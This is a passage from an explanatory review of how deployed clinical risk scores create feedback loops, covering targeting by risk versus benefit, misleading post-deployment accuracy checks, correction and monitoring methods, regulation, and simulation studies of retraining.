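Many scarce resources come as a fixed number of places, which go to the people with the highest scores. The treatment threshold then depends on everyone's scores, so whether one group is treated depends on how other groups scored. As a result, the update map can't be split into a separate map for each group.

Suppose a hospital has 100 treatments and two groups of 100 patients. Treatment lowers the risk from 50% to 20% in group A and from 40% to 30% in group B. The hospital treats the group with the higher score and refits the score each year.

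| Year | Score, group A | Score, group B | Group treated | Events in A | Events in B | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | B | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | B | 50 | 30 | 80 |

The total alternates between 60 and 80 events for as long as the hospital keeps refitting the score. If it had kept its first score, there would have been 60 events every year. The shortage of treatments is enough to cause this alternation, even if no doctor responds strongly to small differences in the score, because one group's place in the queue depends on the other's.

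The only stable arrangement gives 50 treatments to each group. Both groups then have a risk of 35%, so their scores tie, and 70 people have the event, ten more than under the first score. Refitting on all past years also moves both scores towards 35%, but the group with the higher score keeps changing, so the hospital keeps switching which group it treats.

With two groups, this alternation occurs whenever treatment brings the riskier group below the untreated risk of the other. In the earlier example with three groups, treatment lowers the risk in group A only from 80% to 78%. Group A still has the highest risk, so it keeps all the treatments after refitting, and the hospital has 148 events every year. Naive refitting under a fixed capacity therefore moves treatment away from groups where it works well and leaves it where it works poorly. If the hospital had one treatment a year for the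 two people at 80% risk, and tossed a coin whenever their scores tied, the person who can benefit would receive it in only one year out of three on average.

Alternation can also help by accident. If treatment lowered the risk from 50% to 35% in group A and from 40% to 10% in group B, keeping the first score would lead to 75 events every year. Under naive refitting, the total would alternate between 75 and 60. In either version, two years of records contain each group's outcomes with and without treatment. If nothing else has changed between the years, the analysts can subtract the treated risk from the untreated risk in each group, see which group benefits more, and stop reordering the queue by refitted risk.

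### What trials have found

Randomised trials are well suited to testing whether the people at highest risk also benefit most from treatment, because they provide outcomes for comparable people with and without it.

Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed two trials with over 53,000 students at community colleges of the City University of New York. The colleges sent randomly chosen students extra texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In the 2017 trial of 25,167 students, the reminders raised the proportion who applied by the priority deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from 37% to 43%. Athey and colleagues then used the trial data to estimate the results of reminding only half of the students, chosen in various ways.

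Without reminders, 36.5% would have applied on time. Reminding the half least likely to apply would have raised this to about 38.5%, less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone. Reminding a random half would have achieved half of the gain. Athey and colleagues used a causal forest to estimate how much each student would benefit from a reminder. This method repeatedly divides people into subgroups whose estimated treatment effects differ as much as possible, then averages the results over thousands of such divisions. Reminding the half with the largest estimated effects would have raised on-time applications to 41.2%, or 68% of the full gain. They tested each rule on students whose data they had not used to construct it, so fitting noise would not improve a rule's result.

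The reminders worked best on students who were already fairly close to applying. Students who had dropped out during the year were among those who responded less. This result is specific to a weak intervention. A text message may be enough for someone who forgot a form, but a student with bigger obstacles might respond more to an hour with an adviser. Athey and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Ascarza of offers meant to retain customers, in which targeting the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than targeting by the offer's estimated effect on each customer.

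Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for a more general pattern in five trials. The interventions were grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small kindergarten classes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, people at higher risk appeared to benefit more on average, but the margins of error were wide and risk explained little of the variation. Targeting by risk tended to do better than a lottery, though never by a clearly significant margin. Targeting by estimated effect did significantly better than targeting by risk only in the kindergarten trial. In three of the other trials, the two methods were hard to tell apart.

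Sharma and Wilder also tested how much targeting by effect would improve with better estimates. They ranked people by estimates that included their own outcomes in the trial, which nobody could do in practice because those outcomes are unknown when treatment begins. With these estimates, targeting by effect came out clearly ahead in all five trials. The test probably overstates the advantage, because it counts a treated patient who recovered by luck as someone who responded to treatment. The result supports the claim that better estimates could help a lot, but it doesn't establish how much.

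The largest reported difference comes from blood pressure treatment. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023, *International Journal of Epidemiology*) used data on 10,672 people from two trials that compared a systolic target below 120 mmHg with one below 140. According to Inoue's summary in *The High-benefit Approach* (2025), intensive treatment lowered cardiovascular risk by 9.36 percentage points among people with an estimated benefit above zero, and by 1.65 points among those whose systolic pressure was at least 130. But the two rules select different numbers of people, and a rule that selects fewer can have a larger average effect and still prevent fewer events. The figures therefore do not show how many events each rule would prevent with a fixed number of treatments.

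In other cases too, a model that predicts risk well may be little help in predicting who will benefit. Liu and colleagues discuss a US programme that required unemployed people to attend employment services if a model predicted that they would claim unemployment benefits for a long time. Black and colleagues (2003) improved the model's predictions, but found that the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Predicted medical costs, which many US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, can be an even worse guide. Inoue and colleagues analysed an experiment that offered public health insurance to low-income people in Oregon, and found that the people whose blood pressure improved most had previously spent little or nothing on healthcare. A cost model would probably rank such people near the bottom.

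### The case for treating those at highest risk

Risk is much easier to estimate than benefit from treatment. Suppose analysts compare the risks of two groups of m patients, and outcomes within each group have standard deviation s. The standard error of the difference is s√(2/m). To compare the groups' treatment effects, they must split each group into treated and untreated halves, which doubles the standard error, so they need four times as many patients for the same precision. Effects also tend to differ less between groups than risks do. If the two groups' risks differ by 30 percentage points and their effects by 3, detecting the difference in effects takes about 400 times as many patients.

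The student trials support this. In 2017, the actual differences in effect were only about three quarters as large as the causal forest estimated, and that fraction was itself uncertain. Athey and colleagues did better with a simpler method, which predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder and assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the factor were 1.5, a student with a 50% chance would gain 10 percentage points, one with a 10% chance about 4, and one with a 90% chance about 3. The method therefore gives priority to students with intermediate chances. Reminding the half of students it ranked highest would have achieved about 75% of the gain from reminding everyone, compared with 68% for the causal forest.

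Philipona and colleagues tested a related method in simulated trials with 500, 2,000 or 5,000 participants. It first predicts each patient's risk without treatment and then estimates how the treatment's effect varies with that risk. They compared it with a method that lets the effect depend on each of the patient's characteristics separately. The risk-based method was more accurate in most scenarios, even when its assumptions were partly false, but its advantage shrank as the trials grew. Its main weakness is that it cannot detect a characteristic that changes the response to treatment without affecting the risk, such as a gene that only determines how fast the body breaks down a drug.

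These methods estimate benefit from risk, and the people they prioritize may not be those at highest risk. They still need some trial data to establish how risk and benefit are related. A hospital without a trial can often estimate native risk from old records, but it could estimate treatment effects from them only if they contained everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes.

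Sharma and Wilder examined how much this problem matters by distorting their trial data, removing the treated people with the largest estimated effects and the untreated people with the smallest. When they ranked people by estimates that included each person's own outcome, targeting by the distorted effects still did at least as well as targeting by risk, even after fairly heavy removals. When they used estimates that a policymaker could obtain, targeting by effect often had little advantage over targeting by risk even before any removals.

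Sharma and Wilder, like Athey and colleagues, estimated native risk from people who did not receive the treatment, but a hospital that naively refits a score already in use estimates risk after treatment. Ranking patients by that estimate prioritizes neither those in greatest need nor those who would benefit most.

There is also a moral case for prioritizing patients at higher risk, since many people think the worst-off should be helped first. Counting prevented events leaves this view out because it values each one equally. One way to include it is to multiply each person's benefit by a weight that rises with their risk. In the example with three groups, treatment prevents 2 events in group A and 30 in group B, so a hospital that treats group A before group B must value a prevented event in group A more than 15 times as highly as one in group B.

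Sharma and Wilder calculated how large such weights would have to be in their five trials for targeting by risk to come out ahead, comparing a person at the 75th percentile of risk with one at the 25th. With the estimates that included people's own outcomes and a mild distortion of the data, the riskier person's welfare had to count about 26 to 70 times as much. For class sizes, no weight they tried was enough. With the heaviest distortion, a weight of about 1.6 was enough for job training, and the grants in India needed no extra weight. The case for targeting by benefit therefore remains strong even with moderate concern for the worst-off, but only if the estimates of benefit are good.

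Weights cannot represent every moral view. Someone may believe that the person in greatest need should be treated first even if treatment will help them only slightly, and Sharma and Wilder accept that targeting by vulnerability may then be more appropriate. A low estimated benefit can also result from earlier disadvantage, for example if a patient cannot afford to travel to appointments. If a hospital stays within its limits by merely dropping high-risk patients who would gain little from a treatment, those patients lose out. Inoue argues that they should be offered a different treatment.

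Data from Cook County, Illinois, show how the two aims can conflict. For a time, the county recommended supervised release before trial for defendants with high predicted risks of missing court or being arrested again. Liu and colleagues present estimates that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among higher-risk defendants, which supports the county's rule. But the effects were larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants, so choosing people by how much supervision would help them appear in court would change the racial balance of those supervised. Supervision can mean support from counsellors or an electronic tag, so being chosen could be a benefit or a burden. Liu and colleagues consider the evidence too limited to recommend a policy, and ask officials to defend a preference for high-risk people on moral grounds instead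 of assuming that it is efficient.

Even good estimates of benefit may have little influence on treatment. Liu and colleagues also describe a large pilot study that randomised caseworkers' access to a software tool. The tool recommended the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

An organisation can prioritise people by risk and still collect the data it needs to measure benefit. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial of mental health outreach to people whom a model considered likely to return to jail. The outreach team could contact only a limited number of people, so the researchers could form a control group without leaving any capacity unused. They included several tiers of risk because people at moderate risk might respond better than those at the highest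 risk.

*Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for programmes with waiting lists, such as public housing. The programme assigns each new applicant to a priority queue at random, with probabilities that depend on their risk score. People with high scores can have a better chance of a fast queue, but some applicants with the same score end up in slower ones, and comparing them reveals the effect of the help. If the queues influence who applies or when, directly comparing people who did and did not receive help is no longer reliable, but the random assignment still identifies the effect on people whose queue determined whether they received it.

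## Why accuracy after deployment misleads

Hospitals usually check a score in use by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. As the sepsis example showed, a score that leads doctors to prevent events will appear to overestimate risk. The check can also make a good statistical method look worse than a poor one, and a score that is harming patients can pass it.

### A better method that appears worse

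Liley and colleagues simulated a hospital that replaces a crude scoring method with a better one. Each patient has a fixed covariate and an actionable one, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. Native risk is the logistic function of their sum, so it is 50% when the sum is zero and rises smoothly with the sum. The crude method gives one score to everyone with a positive sum and another to everyone else. In a sample of 100 patients from a year without a score, those scores were 73.3% and 20%. The better method is logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as native risk.

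The error in this table is the average absolute difference between a patient's score and their risk.

| Score | Compared with | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Crude, fitted before any score was in use | Native risk | 0.124 |
| Logistic, fitted before any score was in use | Native risk | 0.056 |
| Logistic, fitted while the crude score guided care | Risk under that care | 0.197 |
| Logistic, fitted while the crude score guided care | Native risk | 0.215 |

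Managers who saw an error of 0.124 for the crude score and 0.197 for its replacement would conclude that the replacement was worse and might refuse to adopt it.

The doctors' response caused the reversal. In the simulation, a score of ρ changes the actionable covariate by 3 − 6ρ. The covariate falls by 1.4 for patients with a score of 73.3% and rises by 1.8 for those with a score of 20%, because the hospital moves care from low-scoring patients to high-scoring ones. The risk for a patient whose covariates add up to just over zero falls from 50% to 20%, while the risk for one just under zero rises from 50% to 86%. As the sum increases, risk climbs to 86%, drops to 20% at zero and climbs again. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so it fits this pattern badly. Few real interventions are this strong, and the simulation shows only that such a reversal is possible.

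Liley and colleagues recommend fitting both methods to the same year's data before comparing them. If the old method also does badly on the new data, the interventions may be the cause. Analysts who do not know the risk under the interventions should test both methods on a holdout set, a group of patients without scores. In this simulation, a crude score refitted to the later data would have an error of about 0.33 against native risk, compared with 0.215 for logistic regression. Against the risk under the interventions, the crude score would be more accurate, with an error of about 0.16 compared with 0.197, because its single step falls exactly where the doctors' response changes.

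The managers would still be right to reject this logistic score, because it estimates native risk less accurately than the crude score it would replace. They would be mistaken to blame logistic regression itself, since its error would have been only 0.056 if the analysts had fitted it to the records from before the crude score was in use.

### Harm that raises the AUC

A score can also harm patients while its AUC improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted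 survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it was helping.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive for six months. Without it, 60 and 20 survive. The new policy therefore leads to 20 more deaths. It also widens the survival gap between the two groups, which raises the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.71. An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would call the deployment a success.

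Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful to a group if the group has worse outcomes under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This definition differs from the usual meaning of a self-fulfilling prediction because the AUC measures only ranking. It also includes models that help patients. For example, if the centre had treated nobody and then gave an effective treatment to the patients with the best prognosis, those patients would do even better and the AUC would rise.

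Their main results concern a simple setting. The model uses one feature with two values, such as slow or fast growth, and the proportion of patients with each value stays the same. Doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and now treat only one of the two groups. Care therefore changes for one group alone, and a change in the AUC shows whether that group's outcomes moved towards or away from those of the other. Together with the past policy, this is enough to tell harm from benefit:

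| Patients treated under the new policy | Past policy | Group whose care changes | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the better prognosis | Treat everyone | Worse prognosis, loses treatment | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with the better prognosis | Treat no one | Better prognosis, gains treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with the worse prognosis | Treat everyone | Better prognosis, loses treatment | Benefit | Harm |
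| Those with the worse prognosis | Treat no one | Worse prognosis, gains treatment | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. A score that brings a new and effective treatment to high-risk patients belongs in the last row, where success lowers the AUC. A hospital that withdrew such a score because its AUC fell would lose a tool that was working.

If a hospital used to treat everyone, now uses a model to choose only patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment helps both groups, then the model is always both harmful and self-fulfilling. A high AUC in a validation study doesn't rule this out, because it is true however well the model ranked patients in the old data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also calculated the change in AUC after deployment for many combinations of baseline risk and treatment effect. The AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1,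 even without an extreme treatment effect or a large difference in effect between the groups.

### More than two groups, and mixed past treatment

Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave two cases to future work: features with more than two values, and past policies that varied between patients. Simple examples show that the table can fail in both.

Suppose the cancer centre has three kinds of patient and used to treat them all with radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 80 survive. Of 100 with intermediate tumours, 60 survive with treatment and 20 without. Of 300 with very fast-growing tumours, 90 survive either way. If the centre now treats only the patients with slow-growing tumours, 40 more patients die. The AUC also falls, from 0.71 to 0.65, because patients with intermediate tumours now have a lower survival rate than those with very fast-growing tumours, whom the model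 ranks below them. This fall would count as a benefit under the first row of the table.

Now suppose there are 100 patients with a good prognosis and 100 with a poor one, and doctors used to treat half of each group. Seventy patients survived in the good-prognosis group and 35 in the poor-prognosis group. The hospital then treats everyone with a good prognosis and no one else. If treatment helps the good-prognosis group more, survivors might rise from 70 to 80 in that group and fall from 35 to 30 in the other, so five more patients survive overall. If it helps the poor-prognosis group more, survivors might rise from 70 to 75 in the good-prognosis group and fall from 35 to 25 in the other, so five fewer survive overall. The AUC rises from 0.68 to 0.75 in both cases.

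Most hospitals treated some patients and not others before they had a score, so the table will rarely apply directly. Where it does apply, anyone with the patient records can instead compare outcomes before and after the score was introduced in the one group whose care changed. The table is mainly useful for reading published studies that report only AUCs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for judging a model that a hospital has already deployed without proper evaluation.

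### Calibration before and after

A calibration check would have detected the harm in the two-group radiotherapy example. The model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survive once they lose treatment. But the check would also have flagged a model that improved survival, because any change in outcomes makes a previously calibrated model miscalibrated.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this as a theorem. Suppose a model is calibrated on the historical data and leads doctors to treat one group but not the other. It remains calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

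The word "useless" is too strong in one respect, because withdrawing a treatment that has no effect on survival spares patients its side effects, which was the cancer centre's aim. If radiotherapy had helped neither group, the model would have stayed calibrated and the policy would have been good.

Part of the theorem extends well beyond two groups. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, patients with a given score have the same event rate in both periods. So if the mix of scores has not changed, neither has the overall event rate, regardless of which features the model uses or which patients doctors treated in the past. But a change in treatment can still help some patients and harm others with the same score. Suppose a treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points in half of the patients with a 50% predicted chance of survival and lowers it by 20 points in the other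 half. If all of these patients stop receiving it, half of them still survive, so the model stays calibrated.

Drift can also hide a benefit. If native risk rises from 20% to 25% and doctors who act on the score bring the event rate down to 20%, the score is calibrated in both periods, even though its use prevents five events per hundred patients in the second.

### Correcting accuracy for treatment

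Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them and the model's accuracy falls, effective treatment may be the reason. If clinicians almost never follow them, the recommendations can hardly have caused the fall, and drift or a fault in the model becomes more likely. But adherence alone does not show how much of a fall is due to treatment.

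Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how large this effect could be by altering the records behind a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. They assumed that some patients with an alert received extra treatment, which prevented some of their events. As the proportion of patients treated and the proportion of events prevented both approached 100%, the model's measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its real accuracy stayed the same. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with high scores have fewer events than those with low scores, as one would expect if doctors successfully treat everyone with an alert.

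Ansari and colleagues then derived formulas for the accuracy the model would have had if nobody had seen its alerts. In an invented example, a model gives alerts for 200 of 1,000 patients. Without the alerts, 100 of these 200 would have had the event, as would 40 of the other 800. Doctors who see the alerts prevent 60 of the 100 events.

| Measure | Definition | Observed | Without the alerts' influence |
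|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of patients with an alert who have the event | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | Share of events that had an alert | 50% | 71% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the event who had no alert | 83% | 88% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of patients without an alert who do not have the event | 95% | 95% |

The correction requires one unknown number, Δ, the amount by which the model lowered the overall event rate. Here Δ is 60 in 1,000, or 0.06. Let D be the event and A an alert. The corrected PPV is

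P(D | A) + Δ/P(A)

which gives 0.2 + 0.06/0.2 = 0.5. The corrected sensitivity is

1 − P(D and no A)/(P(D) + Δ)

which gives 1 − 0.04/(0.08 + 0.06) = 0.71. If nothing but the model had changed, Δ would simply be the event rate before deployment minus the rate after. Ansari and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic, and instead calculate

Δ = τ₁p₁ − τ₀p₀

where p₀ and p₁ are the proportions of patients treated before and after deployment, and τ₀ and τ₁ are the average treatment effects among them. If doctors treated 10% of patients before and 25% after, and treatment lowered risk by 40 percentage points in both groups, then Δ = 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.06.

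The hospital must therefore record alerts, treatments, outcomes and every factor that affects both who gets treated and how they fare. If it omits any of these factors, its estimate of the treatment effect may be wrong. In the example, estimating the effect at 50 percentage points instead of 40 would give a corrected PPV of 57.5% instead of 50%. The formulas also assume that each patient receives a single prediction of a yes-or-no outcome, and that the model affects patients only through its alerts and the treatment that follows.

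In a simulation of a million patients, the uncorrected PPV was off by about 65% of its true value when the proportion of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, but became erratic at high thresholds, where few patients have alerts.

If the number of treatments is fixed, as with beds in a full intensive care unit, p₁ equals p₀. Ansari and colleagues point out that errors in the estimated treatment effect then largely cancel, provided they are the same before and after deployment. But the formulas also assume that alerts do not affect patients who have none. This assumption can fail when the number of beds is fixed, because a patient with an alert may take a bed that would have gone to a patient without an alert, whose outcome then gets worse.

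### Monitoring for a change in performance

A hospital may care more about quickly detecting that a model has begun to fail than about estimating its exact accuracy. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) compares ways to detect failure in a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. When a patient leaves hospital, a clinician decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment for five days later. The model predicts the patient's risk of readmission both with and without the appointment.

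Clinicians who trust the model will mostly skip the appointment for healthier patients, so checking its predictions for patients without an appointment against only those who did not get one is misleading. Inverse weighting corrects for this by counting each patient in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment they received. If patients of a certain kind have a 10% chance of leaving without an appointment, each one who does so counts as ten.

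Feng and colleagues combine these weights with a CUSUM chart, a standard tool for quality control in factories. The chart adds up the model's shortfalls from every possible starting date and raises an alarm when the largest total crosses a limit. The researchers consider three criteria for an alarm and two sources of data.

| Criterion for an alarm | Assumptions if the hospital randomises appointments | Assumptions if clinicians choose freely |
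|---|---|---|
| PPV or NPV falls below a set level | Every patient has some chance of each option | The same, and the records contain everything that influences both the choice and the outcome |
| PPV or NPV falls below a set level in a named subgroup | As above | As above |
| Predictions are more extreme than the actual risk in some subgroup | None | The records contain everything that influences both the choice and the outcome |

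All of these methods require a record of each prediction, the clinician's choice, the outcome and the patient's features. If clinicians choose freely, the methods based on PPV and NPV also require a preliminary period in which the hospital observes how clinicians respond to the model and estimates the weights. The third criterion uses no weights, so it doesn't require this period.

In simulations, Feng and colleagues suddenly raised patients' risk by 10 or 20 percentage points, either in everyone or in a subgroup. A chart that ignored the influence of treatment reacted fastest when everyone's risk changed, partly because the PPV had already dropped when the model came into use, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Of the methods that accounted for treatment, the third criterion detected the change most reliably. Randomising appointments helped only if the change affected patients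 who had an appointment. If it affected patients without one, randomisation slowed detection because it left fewer of them.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the third criterion, with clinicians choosing freely, is a reasonable option for this model. Its alarms are harder to interpret, since they may mean that the model has deteriorated or that it was never well calibrated for some small group. It can also test fewer of the model's predictions when clinicians follow the model more closely. If they give every high-risk patient an appointment, for example, no data exist on how such patients would fare without one. The criterion then won't raise a false alarm, but it also can't detect that the model's prediction for those patients has become wrong.

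Ansari and colleagues add that this kind of chart can show that performance has changed, but not by how much. A hospital could use the chart to decide when to investigate, and the corrected formulas to estimate how accurate the model still is.

### Testing whether predictions affect outcomes

These corrections are unnecessary if a model's predictions do not affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl's coin-toss test can establish whether predictions have an effect before anyone trains a model. It requires a record of the randomly assigned predictions and the outcomes, but no data on treatment.

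The number of people the test requires depends on how predictions influence outcomes. In one case that Gower-Winter and Krempl analyse, a correct prediction changes nothing, but a wrong one can cause the outcome it predicts. For example, a patient who would have survived may die if doctors wrongly expect death and offer only palliative care. Suppose that half of all patients would survive with the right care, and that a wrong prediction reverses the outcome in one case in five. Then 60% of patients assigned a prediction of death would die, compared with 40% of those assigned a prediction of survival. By their formula, about 48 patients in each group would be enough for the expected difference to reach significance, though running the test on such patients would be unethical.

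Weak effects can be practically undetectable. Gower-Winter and Krempl applied the test to data from the online fashion shop ZOZOTOWN, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position had a significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect for men was so small, and clicks were so rare, that the test detected it in only about half of random samples of 100,000.

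A negative result is also hard to interpret because effects in opposite directions can cancel. If a high-risk label leads to treatment that helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally, both groups in the test have the same event rate, so the test can't rule out that predictions affect outcomes. The test also assumes that outcomes are known by the time of the analysis, and something like a loan default may take years to occur. A positive result shows that predictions affect outcomes, which makes a simple comparison of the two unsafe, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is failing.

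### Randomising who sees the score

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial for a hospital that mainly wants to know whether a score helps patients. The hospital randomly chooses which caregivers can see the score, then compares their patients' average outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole wards, teams or hospitals. Randomising individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who learns from some patients' scores may treat the others differently too.

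Such a trial needs only a record of each patient's cluster and outcome. It does not require a model of how doctors choose treatments, and drift affects both arms alike. It assumes that the score's influence does not spread between clusters, for example through staff who work on several wards. It also needs many clusters, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. If 20 wards contribute 100 patients each, and differences between wards account for 2% of the variation in outcomes, the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 670 independent ones.

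The result measures the combined effect of the score, the doctors' response and the treatment. If outcomes do not improve, the model may still be accurate, because doctors may have ignored it or had no effective treatment to offer. An improvement does not prove that the model predicts well, since a reminder to examine patients more often might have helped as much.

Balcarcel and colleagues note that these trials are expensive and can take several years, by which time the model may need updating. A trial of one version does not show that the next is safe. In the drug example, a trial of the first score would show a clear benefit, but replacing that score with a naively refitted one would undo the benefit. Comparing outcomes before and after each update would be cheaper, but other changes in care at the same time could distort the result.

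### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers of medical devices that use AI to agree on future updates with it in advance. Under the FDA's final guidance from August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, a plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer first applies to market the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and when a change still requires a new application.

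A plan's ability to prevent naive updating depends on how it validates updates. Suppose a manufacturer promises to refit a score each year and release it only if its predictions match the latest outcomes. The refitted score in the drug example would pass, because it matches outcomes recorded while the old score was in use, and the harm would appear only after its release. A safer plan would test each update against outcomes that the old score did not influence, or correct for that influence.

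For this reason, Liley and colleagues warned in 2021 that an earlier FDA proposal could be seriously flawed. The proposal would have allowed updates as long as the manufacturer monitored performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues made a similar criticism of the FDA's 2023 principles for change control plans and of a European Medicines Agency paper on AI, because the monitoring they describe centres on predictive performance. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction model studies, does not require researchers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments might affect a model's later performance.

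Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that arise.

This requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, amended the Act after delays in technical standards and national oversight. According to the law firm VdA, the rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives the 2027 date for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the National Law Review, credit assessment is in the stand-alone group, whose original date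 was 2 August 2026, while medical devices count as products. The amending regulation also lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products if existing safety law provides equivalent protection, so the rules for medical devices could still change.

The wording of Article 15(4) fits some feedback loops better than others. The self-fulfilling ECMO model is close to what the clause describes. But the first score in the drug example was accurate, and it skewed the next model only because doctors used it well. It is also unclear whether a score that analysts refit by hand once a year "continues to learn". The radiotherapy model does not learn after its release, so the clause would not cover it, even though its use causes deaths while its AUC improves.

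## What simulations and deployed systems have shown

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that feedback loops had appeared in predictive policing but that nobody had yet observed them in healthcare. Most of the medical evidence since then comes from simulations. Researchers take real patient records and change some of the outcomes, as though doctors had acted on a model's predictions, then refit the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. The measured loss depends heavily on which outcomes they change. Studies of deployed systems don't need to assume which outcomes would change, but they usually measure only how predictions affected people, and not how those effects changed the model when it was refitted.

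### Retraining a model that prevents deaths

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. In one simulation, they divided the Boston records into ten equal periods, fitted a model to one period and used it to predict deaths in the next. They then relabelled some of the correctly predicted deaths as survivals and refitted the model.

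They call the proportion changed the effective intervention rate. It combines compliance with effectiveness, so a rate of 5% could mean that doctors act on half of the correct alerts and save a tenth of those patients. After each refit, they reset the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths. A worse model therefore produces more false alarms, which means lower specificity.

A second simulation, on the Mount Sinai records, showed that using one model can distort the data used to train another. In the simulation, doctors first use a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and analysts later train a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. The researchers assumed that preventing the injury would also have prevented the death.

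This table gives the mortality models' specificity, first if nobody had acted on any predictions and then if doctors had. The detailed figures come from the study's preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022).

| Mortality model | Effective intervention rate | Specificity without intervention | Specificity with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained once | 5% | 44% | 27% |
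| Retrained repeatedly, average | 5% | 60% | 48% |
| Retrained repeatedly, average | 50% | 60% | 41% |
| Built after the kidney model | 5% | 63% | 58% |
| Built after the kidney model | 50% | 63% | 54% |

The study's most striking result, a 39% loss of specificity after a single retraining, comes from the first row. Among 900 survivors, false alarms would rise from about 500 to about 660. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the average loss over all retrainings was about half as large.

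These losses are surprisingly large for such a small intervention. If doctors respond to alerts by saving 5% of the patients who would otherwise have died, a 40% risk becomes 38%, which hardly changes how patients rank. The losses also grow oddly slowly as doctors prevent more deaths. Preventing 5% of these deaths lowered average specificity by 12 points, and preventing 50% lowered it by only another seven.

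Another assumption may explain part of this. Vaid and colleagues also supposed that doctors neglect some patients without an alert, so that 1% of those who would have survived die, whatever the intervention rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would die, and that the model flags 90 of them with a specificity of 60%. At the 5% intervention rate, doctors save four or five patients, but neglect kills about five of the 540 patients without an alert who would have survived. Total deaths barely change, but about 15 are now among patients without an alert, up from 10.

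To catch 90% of deaths again, the hospital has to lower its threshold until alerts cover a third of those 15 patients. If the 15 were spread evenly among the patients without alerts, a third of the 540 would also get false alarms, and specificity would fall to 40%. Patients whose deaths the model missed tend to score closer to the threshold than an even spread implies, so specificity would fall less, but the drop could still account for much of the 12 points. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining damages a model even with little or no neglect, although their main figures include neglect.

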